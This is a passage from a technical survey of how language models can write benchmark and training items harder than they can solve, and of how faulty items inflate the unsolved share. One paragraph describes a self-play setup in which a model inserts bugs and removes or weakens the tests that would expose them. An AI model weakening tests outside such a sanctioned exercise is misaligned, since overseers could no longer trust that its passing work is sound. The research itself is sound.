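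Lample and Charton added a third generator, based on integration by parts, which produces short problems with somewhat longer answers. Training on these together with the backward-made problems raised the score on forward-made problems to 56.1%. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) argues that mixing generators may not solve the problem, since the network may simply learn the patterns of each. It also criticises the generators for making training and test problems that are far too similar.

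### Puzzles with planted solutions

Many puzzles ask for values that satisfy a list of constraints. An author can plant a solution by choosing the values first and adding only constraints that those values satisfy. *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2009) describes this as the standard method. To make a colouring puzzle, for instance, the author colours a set of points at random, draws lines only between points of different colours, and erases the colours. The solver has to colour the points so that no line joins two of the same colour.

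Logic puzzles can also be built backward from their answers. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), a study of how readily models give in to false claims, uses puzzles about who lives in which house. Its generator picks a random arrangement and adds true clues until only that arrangement fits. It then deletes every clue that isn't needed to rule out the other arrangements.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat live in houses 1, 2 and 3. The clue "Ann lives immediately to the left of Bob" leaves two arrangements, because Cat could live at either end. Adding "Ann lives somewhere to the left of Cat" leaves only the planted answer. Neither clue is enough alone, so the puzzle needs both. *BeyondBench* (2025), a set of generated reasoning tests, has a similar generator, which makes puzzles harder by favouring complex clues, such as conditional ones, over direct statements.

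### Bugs inserted into working software

For a software problem, the answer is a working program. The author breaks it and asks the solver to repair it. A repair must exist because the original code works, and the checker accepts any repair that passes the program's tests.

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, had a single model insert bugs into real software projects and then repair them. When inserting a bug, the model also removes or weakens the tests that would expose it. It later receives those test changes in reverse as its description of what to fix. Automatic checks confirm that enough tests pass in the original project and that some of them fail after the edit. Another check restores the changed files one at a time, and each restoration must make at least one failing test pass. This rules out changed files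 that don't contribute to the failures.

When told only to insert a bug, the model tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. It produced harder bugs when told to delete large pieces of code or to undo old changes from the project's history. But rewriting deleted code is closer to ordinary programming than to finding a bug.

Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025), in *BugPilot*, tried another way to get harder bugs. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 to add a new feature to a project without breaking anything. Whenever it broke something, they counted that as an accidental bug. They also asked it to insert bugs deliberately, and measured how often models could repair each kind.

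| Source of the bugs | Repaired by Claude Sonnet 4 | Repaired by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed changes that people had made | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| SWE-smith, an earlier collection of synthetic bugs | 65.9% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, deliberately | 54.6% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, by accident | 41.4% | 53.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4 failed to repair almost half of the bugs it wrote deliberately and more than half of those it wrote by accident. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because it wrote the bugs with one set of tools and repaired them with another. A model also wrote the bug reports from the output of the failing tests, and a vague report would lower the repair rate too. Still, GPT-5 did better on both kinds of bug, so a stronger model could repair at least some of the bugs that Claude Sonnet 4 failed to repair.

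In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted failures bug by bug. Their bug-writer and bug-fixer started as copies of the same model, though the writer had extra training in writing bugs. The fixer made four attempts at each of 63 bugs. It failed all four on 47, succeeded every time on 3, and had mixed results on 13. A stronger model repaired 17 of the 47 at least once in four attempts. Neither model repaired the other 30, which may be very hard or may have unclear descriptions. Four failures are also weak evidence that the fixer can't repair a bug.

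### Changing the solution first

*BenchEvolver*, a system from researchers at Berkeley and Tsinghua, uses a version of this approach to make programming problems. A language model starts with an old problem that current models solve reliably and a program that solves it. It first changes the program so that the old method no longer works, then writes a problem statement describing what the new program does. Running the program produces the expected outputs for the tests. These outputs are correct by definition if the statement matches the program, so the main risk is an inaccurate statement.

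One seed, Copy Arrays, gives the solver a list of numbers and a permitted range for each position. The solver has to count the lists that stay within these ranges and have the same differences between neighbours as the original. Every such list is the original with some constant *d* added to each number. Each range permits an unbroken run of values for *d*, so the solver only has to find where the runs overlap.

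The author replaced subtraction with XOR, which compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ. Each position has a known number *p*, and the solver now has to count the starting values *x* for which *x* XOR *p* falls within the permitted range at every position. If *p* is 2 and the range is 1 to 2, then 0 and 3 work but 1 and 2 don't. The starting values that work no longer form an unbroken run, so a fast solution has to work through the binary digits. According to the *BenchEvolver* project page, the models solved the seed in eight of eight attempts and the new problem in four of eight.

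Before measuring difficulty, the system compares the reference program's outputs with those from two other sources that work only from the problem statement. One is a simple brute-force program, which for the XOR problem could try every starting value. The other is a model that predicts the outputs of the public examples. If the three disagree, the system tries to repair the faulty part and rejects the item after three failed repairs. It also runs the brute-force program on the hidden tests, but this often takes too long on large ones, and then nothing else checks the reference program's output.

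An item passes this check only if a model can write a correct but slow solution from the statement, so the difficulty of an accepted item probably lies mostly in finding a fast solution.

The system then keeps the item only if the target models used to measure difficulty do worse on it than on the seed. A record of earlier successes and failures guides the next change. The table shows how many seeds led to at least one accepted item. Claude Code Opus 4.7 then judged whether the accepted items were valid.

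| Method | Author | Easy seeds | Medium seeds | Hard seeds | Valid items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement first | GPT-5.4-mini | 12 of 22 | 11 of 23 | 6 of 20 | 79.3% |
| No record of earlier attempts | GPT-5.4-mini | 13 of 22 | 15 of 23 | 9 of 20 | 86.2% |
| Full system | GPT-5.4-mini | 17 of 22 | 16 of 23 | 12 of 20 | 97.7% |
| Full system | Gemini-3-Flash | 18 of 22 | 14 of 23 | 16 of 20 | 89.9% |
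| Full system | Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 14 of 22 | 15 of 23 | 7 of 20 | 93.4% |
| Full system | Gemini-3.1-Pro | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 96.7% |

With the same model writing the items, the full system produced valid items 97.7% of the time, compared with 79.3% when the model wrote the statement first. Writing the solution first can't explain the whole difference, because validity dropped to 86.2% when the researchers removed only the record of earlier attempts. The 79.3% figure is based on items from only 29 seeds.

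The method also works for scientific programming, though with weaker checks. Brute force is rarely possible there, so a model writes a solution from the problem statement, and the best of three tries has to pass at least half the tests. Gemini-3.1-Pro produced accepted items from 17 of 28 seeds, and 88.9% of the items were valid. In one seed, the solver has to write a program that simulates a pendulum from known settings. In the new item, the solver has to work out the starting conditions and settings from a few observations. An author can make test data for this by choosing the settings and running the simulation.

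### How far pass rates fell

The largest experiment used LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition programming problems. Gemini-3.1-Pro turned 43 hard seed problems into 55 new items, and the average pass rate of eight models fell from 87.0% on the seeds to 45.7% on the new items. Gemini-3-Flash turned 23 medium seeds into 35 items, and the average fell from 96.5% to 69.6%. Both models also did worse on their own items than on the seeds. Gemini-3.1-Pro fell to 56.8% on the hard set, and Gemini-3-Flash fell from 88.0% to 67.1% on the medium set.

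People then reviewed the items for correctness and quality. The researchers kept the 64 of 90 items that scored at least 3 out of 5 for quality and that the eight models together solved between 5% and 75% of the time. These 64 items and 27 difficult problems from the original collection form the benchmark LiveCodeBench-Plus, on which the eight models score between 27.5% and 62.6%. The fall from 87.0% to 45.7% covers all 55 hard items, including 11 that are not in the benchmark.

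These figures may be flawed. The system selected items using four attempts by each target model, the reported pass rates also come from four attempts per model, and *BenchEvolver* mentions no fresh run. If the same attempts were used for both, the target models' pass rates on the new items are too low. For example, if two models each solve an item 80% of the time, there is about a one in five chance that they succeed in five or fewer of eight attempts between them, which makes the item look harder than it is. The pass rates on the seeds are too high, because the system chose problems on which the target models had just done well.

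The target models for the hard set were GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro. The other six models had no part in selecting those items, but their average still fell 41 points, from about 84% to 43%, compared with 42 points for the two target models. Testing the target models on items they helped select therefore explains little of the overall fall.

Gemini-3.1-Pro wrote the hard items and was also one of the models used to select them, so its own score of 56.8% is one of the two that may be too low. A fresh set of cold solves would settle this. The scores on LiveCodeBench-Plus have no such check, because the researchers used all eight models' results to choose its items.

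### Training a model on its own items

The researchers also had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, write harder versions of problems that it had solved five times out of five. This gave 586 new items from 404 seed problems. The model solved each new item less often than its seed, but at least once. The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions, on the 880 original problems, its own items, or both.

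| Training problems | LiveCodeBench v6, hard | LiveCodeBench-Pro, easy | Medium items by Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 64.6% | 30.5% |
| Original problems | 45.1% | 70.8% | 33.7% |
| Its own items | 47.6% | 71.8% | 38.2% |
| Both | 48.7% | 72.9% | 37.3% |

The model improved more on all three tests when trained on its own items than on the originals, even though there were fewer of them. But the advantage was small, about two problems out of 80 on one public test and one out of 96 on the other. Each score is the best reached at any point in training, which inflates the results for all the trained versions. The result suggests that the model could learn from items it had written itself, but not that it learned much.

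### Other answers that fit

A model knows the answer it built a problem from, but the problem may have others. A colouring puzzle with few lines between its points can have a huge number of solutions. The simplest remedy, as with the graph paths mentioned earlier, is a checker that tests whether a reply meets the problem's conditions. The checkers for integrals and bugs work the same way.

When an item needs a single answer, mathematics sometimes guarantees that there is only one. For example, a number has only one set of prime factors. For one family of constraint puzzles, *Quiet Planting in the Locked Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2009) shows that, with enough constraints, the planted solution is very likely the only one, apart from a possible mirror image. In programming, the problem statement can include a rule for breaking ties. *BenchEvolver* tells the problem writer to state such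 rules, for example that the leftmost of several equal choices counts.

Generators of house puzzles check that a puzzle has only one solution by running a program that counts solutions. This check makes it harder to show that an author can't solve its own items, because a program that can confirm there is only one solution can usually also find it. An author with a code tool could run the same program in its cold solve, so the puzzle would be too hard only for solvers without such a tool.

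In *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry*, Ahmadi, Banihashem and colleagues (2026) give a method for planting several solutions in a formula, at distances the problem's author chooses. They prove that a broad class of algorithms, those that work from statistical averages over the clauses, has difficulty distinguishing the resulting formulas from random ones.

### Traces of the construction

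The 3-SAT formulas in the previous section revealed their planted answer because most of their entries were true under it. *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* (2013) describes "quiet" plantings, which remove this bias by making true and false entries equally common.

Removing one kind of trace can leave another. Suppose every clause has three entries, of which an odd number must be true. This allows four combinations, one with all three entries true and three with exactly one true. Half of all entries are then true, and pairs of entries show no bias either, so methods that look for statistical bias would find nothing. But each clause is now a simple equation about odd and even numbers, and a computer can solve a thousand such equations in seconds by the elimination method taught in school.

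In software, the traces can be much cruder. A project's version history may contain the original code, so Wei and colleagues delete the history before the solver starts. They also forbid the author to leave comments that mention the bug. Subtler traces are harder to remove. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) represented the content of bugs as lists of numbers and found that bugs from the same source tended to have similar lists. A solver that has seen many bugs from one author could learn where that author tends to put them.

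A model can try known shortcuts on the items it writes and discard any that can be solved that way. This can't rule out shortcuts that nobody has thought of, which is a particular worry when the items are meant to test a successor. A stronger model might notice a pattern that today's models miss, and its high score would then partly reflect knowledge of how the items were made.

### Whether derived problems resemble natural ones

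A planted bug may be a poor stand-in for a real mistake. Choi and colleagues compared repairs on three sets of faulty programs for the same 127 programming tasks. In one set, people had put one to four small mistakes into each correct program, and GPT-5.2 repaired 67.7% of the programs. In the other two, the programs were models' own failed attempts at the tasks, and GPT-5.2 repaired only 44.9% and 50.4%. This makes sense because a planted bug leaves the rest of a correct program in place, while a failed attempt may have taken the wrong approach from the start.

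They also found that a model trained on bugs it wrote itself drifted towards writing difficult but unrealistic ones. It kept getting better at repairing those, while its repairs of human-made bugs improved at first and then got worse. Adding 900 real reference bugs to the training raised the average repair rate across four sources from 29.1% to 36.1%, and as few as 50 helped.

The accidental bugs of Sonwane and colleagues are another response to this objection. They resembled real bugs more closely in their mix of types than deliberate bugs did. But they were unrealistically large, involving changes to 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.2 for the real bugs in SWE-bench Verified.

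*BenchEvolver* starts from seed problems that people wrote, which should keep its items closer to natural ones. Six expert competitive programmers reviewed seeds and new items without knowing which was which. They rated the new items as clearer (4.83 out of 5, against 4.45 for the seeds) and much harder (3.21 against 1.83). The new items also covered 30 categories of algorithm, compared with 19 for the seeds.

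Clear, varied items can still measure something different from the problems they came from. Qwen-3.7-Max had the lowest pass rate of the eight models on the hard seeds (74.4%) but the second highest on the items derived from them (58.6%). DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 83.7% on the seeds but only 23.2% on the derived items. Differences in the models' reasoning settings, or the ten-minute limit on each call, may explain part of this. But an evaluator who used the derived items as a harder version of the seeds would have ranked these two models in the opposite order.

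## Joining and disguising problems already solved

A *composed item* joins several subproblems whose answers the author already has, usually in a chain where the answer to each subproblem becomes a number or a name in the next. The author works on one subproblem at a time, while the solver sees only the finished chain. The answer to the last subproblem is the reference answer for the whole chain. The method suits language models, since the new problems they write mostly recombine known techniques, as Zhou and colleagues found with *AutoCode*.

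*R-Horizon* (2025) is a benchmark that links mathematics problems so that each depends on the previous answer. Suppose the first problem's answer is 12, and the second includes a 7 that is needed to solve it. The benchmark replaces the 7 with the letter *v* and adds that *v* is the previous answer minus 5. The second problem's answer stays the same, so the author doesn't have to solve either problem again. Almost any two problems about whole numbers can be linked this way, even unrelated ones.

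### The arithmetic of a chain

If a solver gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% per step, it gets all 20 steps of a 20-step chain right about 36% of the time.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all 20 right | Longest chain solved at least half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 6 steps |
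| 95% | 36% | 13 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 68 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 692 steps |

A test made of 20-step chains quickly loses its difficulty as models improve, because a model that goes from 95% to 99% accuracy per step more than doubles its score. But the test's author can easily make the chains longer.

The same arithmetic applies to the author. If it solves 20 parts once each, at 95%, its reference answer is wrong about 64% of the time, and splitting the work has gained it nothing. But it can check each part before moving on, for example by attempting the part until one answer has come up three more times than any other. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for this method. It raises the success rate per part from 95% to 99.985%, even if all the wrong attempts agree, and the whole chain is then right 99.7% of the time. Repeating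 attempts only removes random slips, though. If the author misremembers a fact, it will probably misremember it on every attempt.

Joining correct answers can also produce a wrong one. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, trained small models on answers composed from the models' own answers to smaller problems. For long additions, they added blocks of digits separately and wrote the results side by side. This works for 1133 + 2244, where 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77 give 3377. For 1160 + 2245, the two sums, 33 and 105, are also correct, but joining them gives 33105 instead of 3405 because the rule ignores the carry from 60 + 45. When the researchers left such cases in the training data, the models improved at first and then got worse.

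### Where independence fails

The figure of 36% assumes that errors at different steps are independent. Without that assumption, *Odds Law* (2026) gives a range of 0% to 95% for how often twenty steps all succeed when each succeeds 95% of the time. The rate is 95% if the errors all fall in the same runs, and 0% if every run contains exactly one error.

A solver can do better than the formula predicts by noticing an impossible intermediate result and going back, or worse because one mistake may lead to others. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, then asked for a running total of the numbers as the words came up one by one. Almost every model got the first step right, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, had a less than even chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. When the researchers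 planted errors in earlier turns, the models made more errors later. Models that reasoned at length before answering were not affected by the planted errors.

Steps can also interfere with each other or use up a shared token limit. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 250 pairs of unrelated mathematics problems. When both answers had to fit within 10,240 tokens, the models solved both problems in a single run only 8.2% of the time on average. When the problems came one after the other, each with its own 10,240 tokens, the models solved the second problem in 47% to 62% of pairs, given up to four tries. The two figures measure different things, so they can't be compared directly, but a tight token limit can clearly make two manageable problems look very hard.

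### CHASE

*How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau, 2025) presents CHASE, a system designed to produce test items that the model writing them would struggle to solve. CHASE starts with an easy problem whose answer is known and builds it into a harder one, hiding parts of the solution along the way, so it doesn't need to solve the finished problem to get the answer.

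In school mathematics, the starting problem might end with Jack having 4 pens. The model writing the problem adds that Jill has three times as many pens as Jack has now, and asks for Jill's total instead. The answer is 12, and the 4 appears nowhere in the text. The model repeats this to build problems up to eight steps deep. Two other models solve each addition on its own, and CHASE discards the addition if either gets a different answer from the writing model's.

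For document questions, one model writes a question and an answer made of several points, then scatters the points across long documents, along with material that answers similar questions. For instance, a student who wants to refuse a rent increase has to read past advice on raising the rent of a sublet flat. A second model checks that the documents contain every point of the answer and no extra ones.

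For code, the author writes small functions and then a larger one that calls at least four of them. The solver gets a description of the larger function and has to write it using the small functions, which are mixed in with 100 irrelevant ones. CHASE runs the author's version against tests before accepting the item.

| Field | Author | Items | Author's own score | Best score (Gemini-1.5-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
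| Document questions | GPT-4o | 671 | 55.3% | 63.2% |
| Code | GPT-4o-mini | 500 | 18.8% | 38.2% |
| School mathematics | GPT-4o-mini | 500 | 48.4% | 65.4% |

These models are all from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of how hard the items would be today. Still, the models that wrote items failed about half or more of their own.

Some of that difficulty came from filtering, though. In mathematics, Patel and colleagues removed roughly three quarters of the problems that GPT-4o-mini solved, which cut the set from about 1,500 to 500. If they removed nothing else, GPT-4o-mini must have solved about 1,330 of the 1,500 chains it wrote, or 89%. The 170 or so that it failed, including any marked as failures because the stored answer was wrong, would all have stayed in and would make up a third of the benchmark. They did not check every item by hand, and they say that some are probably ambiguous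 or wrong.

Filtering can't fully explain why CHASE's problems are difficult. The researchers also filtered problems that a model had rewritten directly to make them harder, and GPT-4o still solved 88.9% of those, compared with 59.8% of CHASE's. They found errors in 34 of 100 rewritten problems, which the 88.9% figure seems to exclude.

Unlike CHASE, *MindLoom* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes problems harder step by step without keeping track of the answer. The system then attempts each finished problem three times. If all three attempts fail, it has no verified answer and leaves the problem out of its training data.

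### Longer chains and newer models

*R-Horizon* tested 25 models on chains of competition problems, and counted a chain as solved only if every answer in it was right. The last column below is the single-problem score raised to the fifth power, which is the score a model would get on a chain of five problems if its success on each were independent of the others.

| Model and problems | One problem | Five chained | Five, if independent |
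|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 87.3% | 24.6% | 51% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 92.3% | 29.2% | 67% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 93.7% | 69.2% | 72% |

Qwen3 did about as well on the 2024 problems as expected if its success on each problem were independent of the others, but both models did far worse on the 2025 problems. The sums that link the problems caused few of the errors. The models mostly made ordinary mistakes in individual problems, and they often stopped before reaching the end. They also spent more of their reasoning on the early problems than on the later ones.

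The best evidence on current models comes from *CodeWalk* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026). Its items can be written without a language model. For bug repair, a program searches a project's history for a version that contains two or three known bugs in files that their fixes share. It keeps the item only if the original fixes work together. The solver sees the failing tests but isn't told how many bugs there are. For proofs, the program chains verified functions and deletes the annotations that a proof checker needs. In the third task in the table, the solver judges whether two chained programs do the same thing.

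| Task and model | 1 part | 2 parts | 3 parts | 10 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug repair, GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 86.5% | 78.6% | none built |
| Bug repair, Kimi-K3 | 82.0% | 61.5% | 43.5% | none built |
| Proofs, GPT-5.6-Sol | 94.0% | 69.0% | 35.0% | 0% |
| Proofs, Kimi-K3 | 87.9% | 69.6% | 57.9% | 0% |
| Equivalence, GPT-5.6-Sol | 98.8% | 90.2% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Equivalence, Kimi-K3 | 95.3% | 87.8% | 90.5% | 73.3% |

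GPT-5.6-Sol fixed all 200 single bugs, which puts its true success rate above about 98.5% with 95% confidence. If bugs were independent, it should fix three at once at least 95% of the time, but it did so 78.6% of the time. The gap is wider in proofs, where the success rate for three functions was 35%, compared with a predicted 83%.

Fang and colleagues attribute much of this to interference, where fixing one bug disturbs the code around another. They count a failure as interference if the model could fix each of the bugs separately. By that measure, interference explains all of GPT-5.6-Sol's failures, but only because the model fixed every bug when it was presented separately. Kimi-K3's result is more informative. Interference explains 39% of its failures, and the other 61% involved at least one bug that it couldn't fix even in isolation.

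### Search questions with the names removed

An author can also make a solved problem harder by disguising it. CHASE hides the needed facts in long text, and lengthening that text beyond 50,000 tokens lowered the models' scores by up to 70%. In search questions, the author usually hides the names instead.

These questions are patterned on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions for models that can browse the web. According to *LakeQA* (2026), BrowseComp's question writers started from a known fact and added conditions until only that fact fitted. Models can now build similar questions by following links. The pipeline in *K2-Horizon* (2026) moves through Wikipedia to increasingly widely linked pages until it reaches a recognisable subject. It drops the chain if it can't find a supporting passage for every link. The question then follows the chain in reverse, from the famous subject to the obscure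 one, and describes each page in between only by its relation to the previous page.

Following the links is much easier in one direction than in the other. A little-known footballer's page links to his club's page, which links to its city's page, so getting from the player to the city takes two clicks. Someone who starts with the city has to sift through clubs and squads to find the player.

Vague wording widens the gap between how hard an item is to write and how hard it is to solve. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) lists the standard edits, such as changing "founded in 1949" to "founded in the late 1940s", or replacing a founder's name with his profession and first initial. For each edit, the writer needs only one sentence, but the solver has more candidates to check.

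*WebSailor* (Li, Zhang and Yin, 2025) combined both methods. Li and colleagues started from rare entries in a public database, built branching networks of facts, then took pieces of these networks and blurred the details. With browsing tools, o4-mini answered 47.3% of the resulting questions and DeepSeek-R1 answered 38.9%. The same models scored 90.2% and 84.4% on an earlier synthetic set. Li and colleagues admit that the low scores are partly due to questions with more than one possible answer. One of their two sample questions asks for a piece of music closely associated with a South American capital, but the stored answer is "the Rue de Rivoli", a street in Paris, which looks like a plain mistake.

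Such questions are still hard for newer models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes chains of up to ten links, and an automated critic checks that they are clear and have no shortcuts. Qwen3.5-397B answered 39% of these questions correctly, and Kimi-K2.6 answered 43%.

But hard search questions may not measure searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that one model, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions within four tries without tools, apparently by guessing from the clues. When the researchers let it search a collection with the supporting documents removed, its score fell to 8.0%. They also had people write new questions about obscure events of the previous 90 days. Every model scored below 2% on these without tools. With search, the models scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although human searchers needed about as much effort for both sets.

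### A disguise that adds nothing worth measuring

Restating a known theorem in unfamiliar terms can be a fair test. For example, if each of 120 towns has a direct road to exactly five others, the roads have 120 × 5 = 600 ends in total. Each road has two ends, so there are 300 roads. An author could replace the towns with researchers and the roads with pairs who have written a paper together. The solver then has to recognise that it is the same problem, a skill mathematicians value.

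Now suppose that the author keeps the towns but replaces the number 120 with a statement that there are as many towns as letters "e" in the five paragraphs below. The author counted the letters with one line of code, so the reference answer is still 300. The item is valid and has only one answer.

If a solver without code counts each paragraph correctly 60% of the time, its pass rate drops from nearly 100% to about 8%, the chance of getting all five counts right. An evaluator who looked only at the topic and the score would conclude that the solver is bad at graph theory, even though the difficulty disappears when the solver has a code tool.

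### A new ability, or the same one for longer?

A sceptic can argue that composed items measure no ability their author lacks. On this view, the author can solve every part and the whole contains nothing else, so a solver that fails the whole must have slipped on one of the parts. The solver would avoid such slips by splitting the task and checking each piece, as the author did.

The author can usually solve every part, since otherwise it would have no reliable answer to store. Whether the whole requires anything more depends on how the author joined the parts. In *R-Horizon*'s chains and CHASE's word problems, joining adds only a little arithmetic. Other ways of joining add requirements that none of the parts has on its own. When bugs share a file, each fix has to work alongside the others, and in a chain of proofs, what the solver proves about one function has to be strong enough for the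 next function to use.

If failures were only random slips, the score on joined problems would be about the product of the scores on the parts. Qwen3's score on the 2024 competition problems is close to that product, which supports the sceptic. Most of the other scores are lower, so something besides random slips is going wrong, but it isn't necessarily a missing skill. A model that stops after the fourth of five problems, or runs out of tokens, may know how to do the fifth. Even in the proof task, GPT-5.6-Sol had used all ten rounds of repair in every outright verification failure, and some of those attempts might have succeeded with more.

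The claim that splitting a problem removes its difficulty has strong support. Meyerson and colleagues built a system from gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length, and tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, the system made all 1,048,575 required moves without a mistake. Leading models working alone had failed beyond five or six disks. The researchers asked for one move per call, discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted, and kept sampling replies until one move led by three votes.

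But the researchers had told the model the winning strategy and what counted as one step. Their result shows that splitting a problem works when somebody supplies the split. A chain of numbered mathematics problems is already split, so a solver could take the problems one by one, but with a blurred search question the solver has to work out which clue to start from. Splitting also helps less when the pieces have to fit together. GPT-5.6-Sol worked on the joined bugs and proofs in many steps, with tools, and its scores still fell sharply.

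Even if the sceptic is right that a composed item measures only reliability over more steps, Sinha and colleagues argue that this reliability is an ability in its own right. They gave models the plan and all the necessary facts, and the models still differed widely in how many steps they could carry out in one response. GPT-5 managed more than 2,100, while the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432. *h1* (2025) likewise defines reasoning reliably over many dependent steps as a capability, and trains models for it on chains of short problems.

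Training can make a model more reliable on chains of problems, and it may help with more than chains. *R-Horizon* compared two versions of a small model, one trained on single problems and one on pairs. The version trained on pairs solved 34.1% of two-problem chains, against 16.7% for the other. It also did better on single problems from the same competition, solving 65.4% against 57.9%. Testing whether a model can get through a long series of problems is also useful because anyone who gives a model a week's work cares whether it finishes.

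Still, reliability is a weak basis for saying that an author can't solve what it wrote. An author that built a chain by solving and checking one part at a time already has a method for solving it, and its cold solve should be allowed to use that method. It could probably solve many chains of easy problems this way. The joined bugs and proofs are better candidates for items the author can't solve, because a solver that has finished every part separately may still have work to do.

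## Telling a hard item from a faulty one

The puzzle about 120 towns, each with a direct road to exactly five others, becomes impossible with 121 towns, because the roads would have 605 ends, which can't be paired up. If the author's program halves 605 and drops the remainder, it stores 302 as the reference answer, and a solver that correctly points out the contradiction is marked wrong. The 120-town puzzle is sound, but if the author doesn't halve the 600 ends, the reference answer is wrong and good solvers fail. A solver can also fail if the statement doesn't say whether a two-way road counts once or twice and the solver picks the reading the author didn't intend.

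None of these items is hard, but all of them could have a pass rate of zero. Every experiment on whether models can write items they can't solve relies on failed cold solves, and a failed cold solve is little evidence that an item is hard unless the item is valid.

### How a few faulty items fill the unsolved pile

Suppose an author writes 1,000 items, of which 60 (6%) are faulty and never count as solved. About 38 (4%) of the 940 valid items are too hard for every solver. The 98 unsolved items look like the hardest in the set, but 60 of them (61%) are faulty.

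The table gives the faulty share of the unsolved pile under other assumptions.

| Faulty items in the whole set | If 20% of valid items defeat every solver | If 4% do | If 1% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 74% | 92% |
| 6% | 24% | 61% | 86% |
| 2% | 9% | 34% | 67% |
| 0.5% | 2% | 11% | 33% |

The share grows from left to right because better solvers solve more of the valid items, while the faulty ones stay unsolved. If the solver can't solve 4% of the valid items, then 90% of the unsolved items will be valid only if no more than about one item in 225 is faulty.

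In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured this effect on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used to test image classifiers. People have since relabelled its 50,000 validation photos, and according to one of these relabellings, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Among the 1,892 photos that all 66 classifiers got wrong, 61% of the labels were wrong, excluding a few unclear cases. (The match with the invented example is a coincidence.) Only 11% of these 1,892 photos showed a single, correctly labelled object that no classifier recognised, which is what someone collecting hard photos wants.

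Guo writes the relationship as *θ* = *πc*/*f*, where *θ* is the share of unsolved items that are faulty, *π* is the share of all items that are faulty, *c* is the share of faulty items that stay unsolved, and *f* is the share of all items that stay unsolved. The invented example sets *c* to 1. In the ImageNet data, *c* comes to only about a fifth, because classifiers often pick the same wrong label as the dataset and are counted as correct. When the answers are long numbers, solvers rarely match a wrong answer in the key unless they make the same mistake as the author.

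### Audits of tests that people wrote

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. Three experts reviewed each task before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each of these tasks and found material flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the description doesn't mention. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

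In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description doesn't include that name. A solver can fix the problem and still fail because it gave its function a different name.

Solving a task doesn't show that the task is sound. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model recalled the project's release notes, which mention the undocumented parameter that the tests required.

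The proportion can be far higher than 59.4%. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review questions from three benchmarks on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. The physicists blamed the benchmark or its grader in 148 of 152 cases and the model in four. They saw the model's answers while deciding, which may have made them more lenient, but only a lot of leniency would change the overall result. The three benchmarks draw on existing exercises and exams, so a strong model should find few of the questions hard, which puts these benchmarks near the right-hand side of the table.

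Test items written by experts can still have many faults. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the research-level problems in FrontierMath, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports an update that addressed errors in 42% of them, correcting 135 and removing 12. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) notes that an earlier AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test covering many subjects. They approved 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and couldn't settle the remaining 689. After the repairs, models scored 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose statement or answer had been wrong.

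By these standards, 6% is a good faulty rate for a hard test. The rate for *BenchEvolver* also looks respectable, with a model judging 2% to 10% of the accepted items invalid. But the table shows that such rates are still too high for anyone who then keeps only the items the solving model gets wrong.

The problems that no model solves can still be mostly sound if enough of the valid ones are hard. In *SOOHAK* (2026), Son, Kim and colleagues collected new problems from mathematicians, and none of the models they tested could solve 124 of the 340 in the main set. An outside organisation flagged about 5% of a random sample from the wider collection. If 5% of the 340 were faulty and no model solved any of those 17, they would make up only 14% of the unsolved problems. The 5% may be too low, because errors in problems this difficult are hard to spot. Son and colleagues say that full validation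 is sometimes infeasible at this level.

### Items that failed by bad luck

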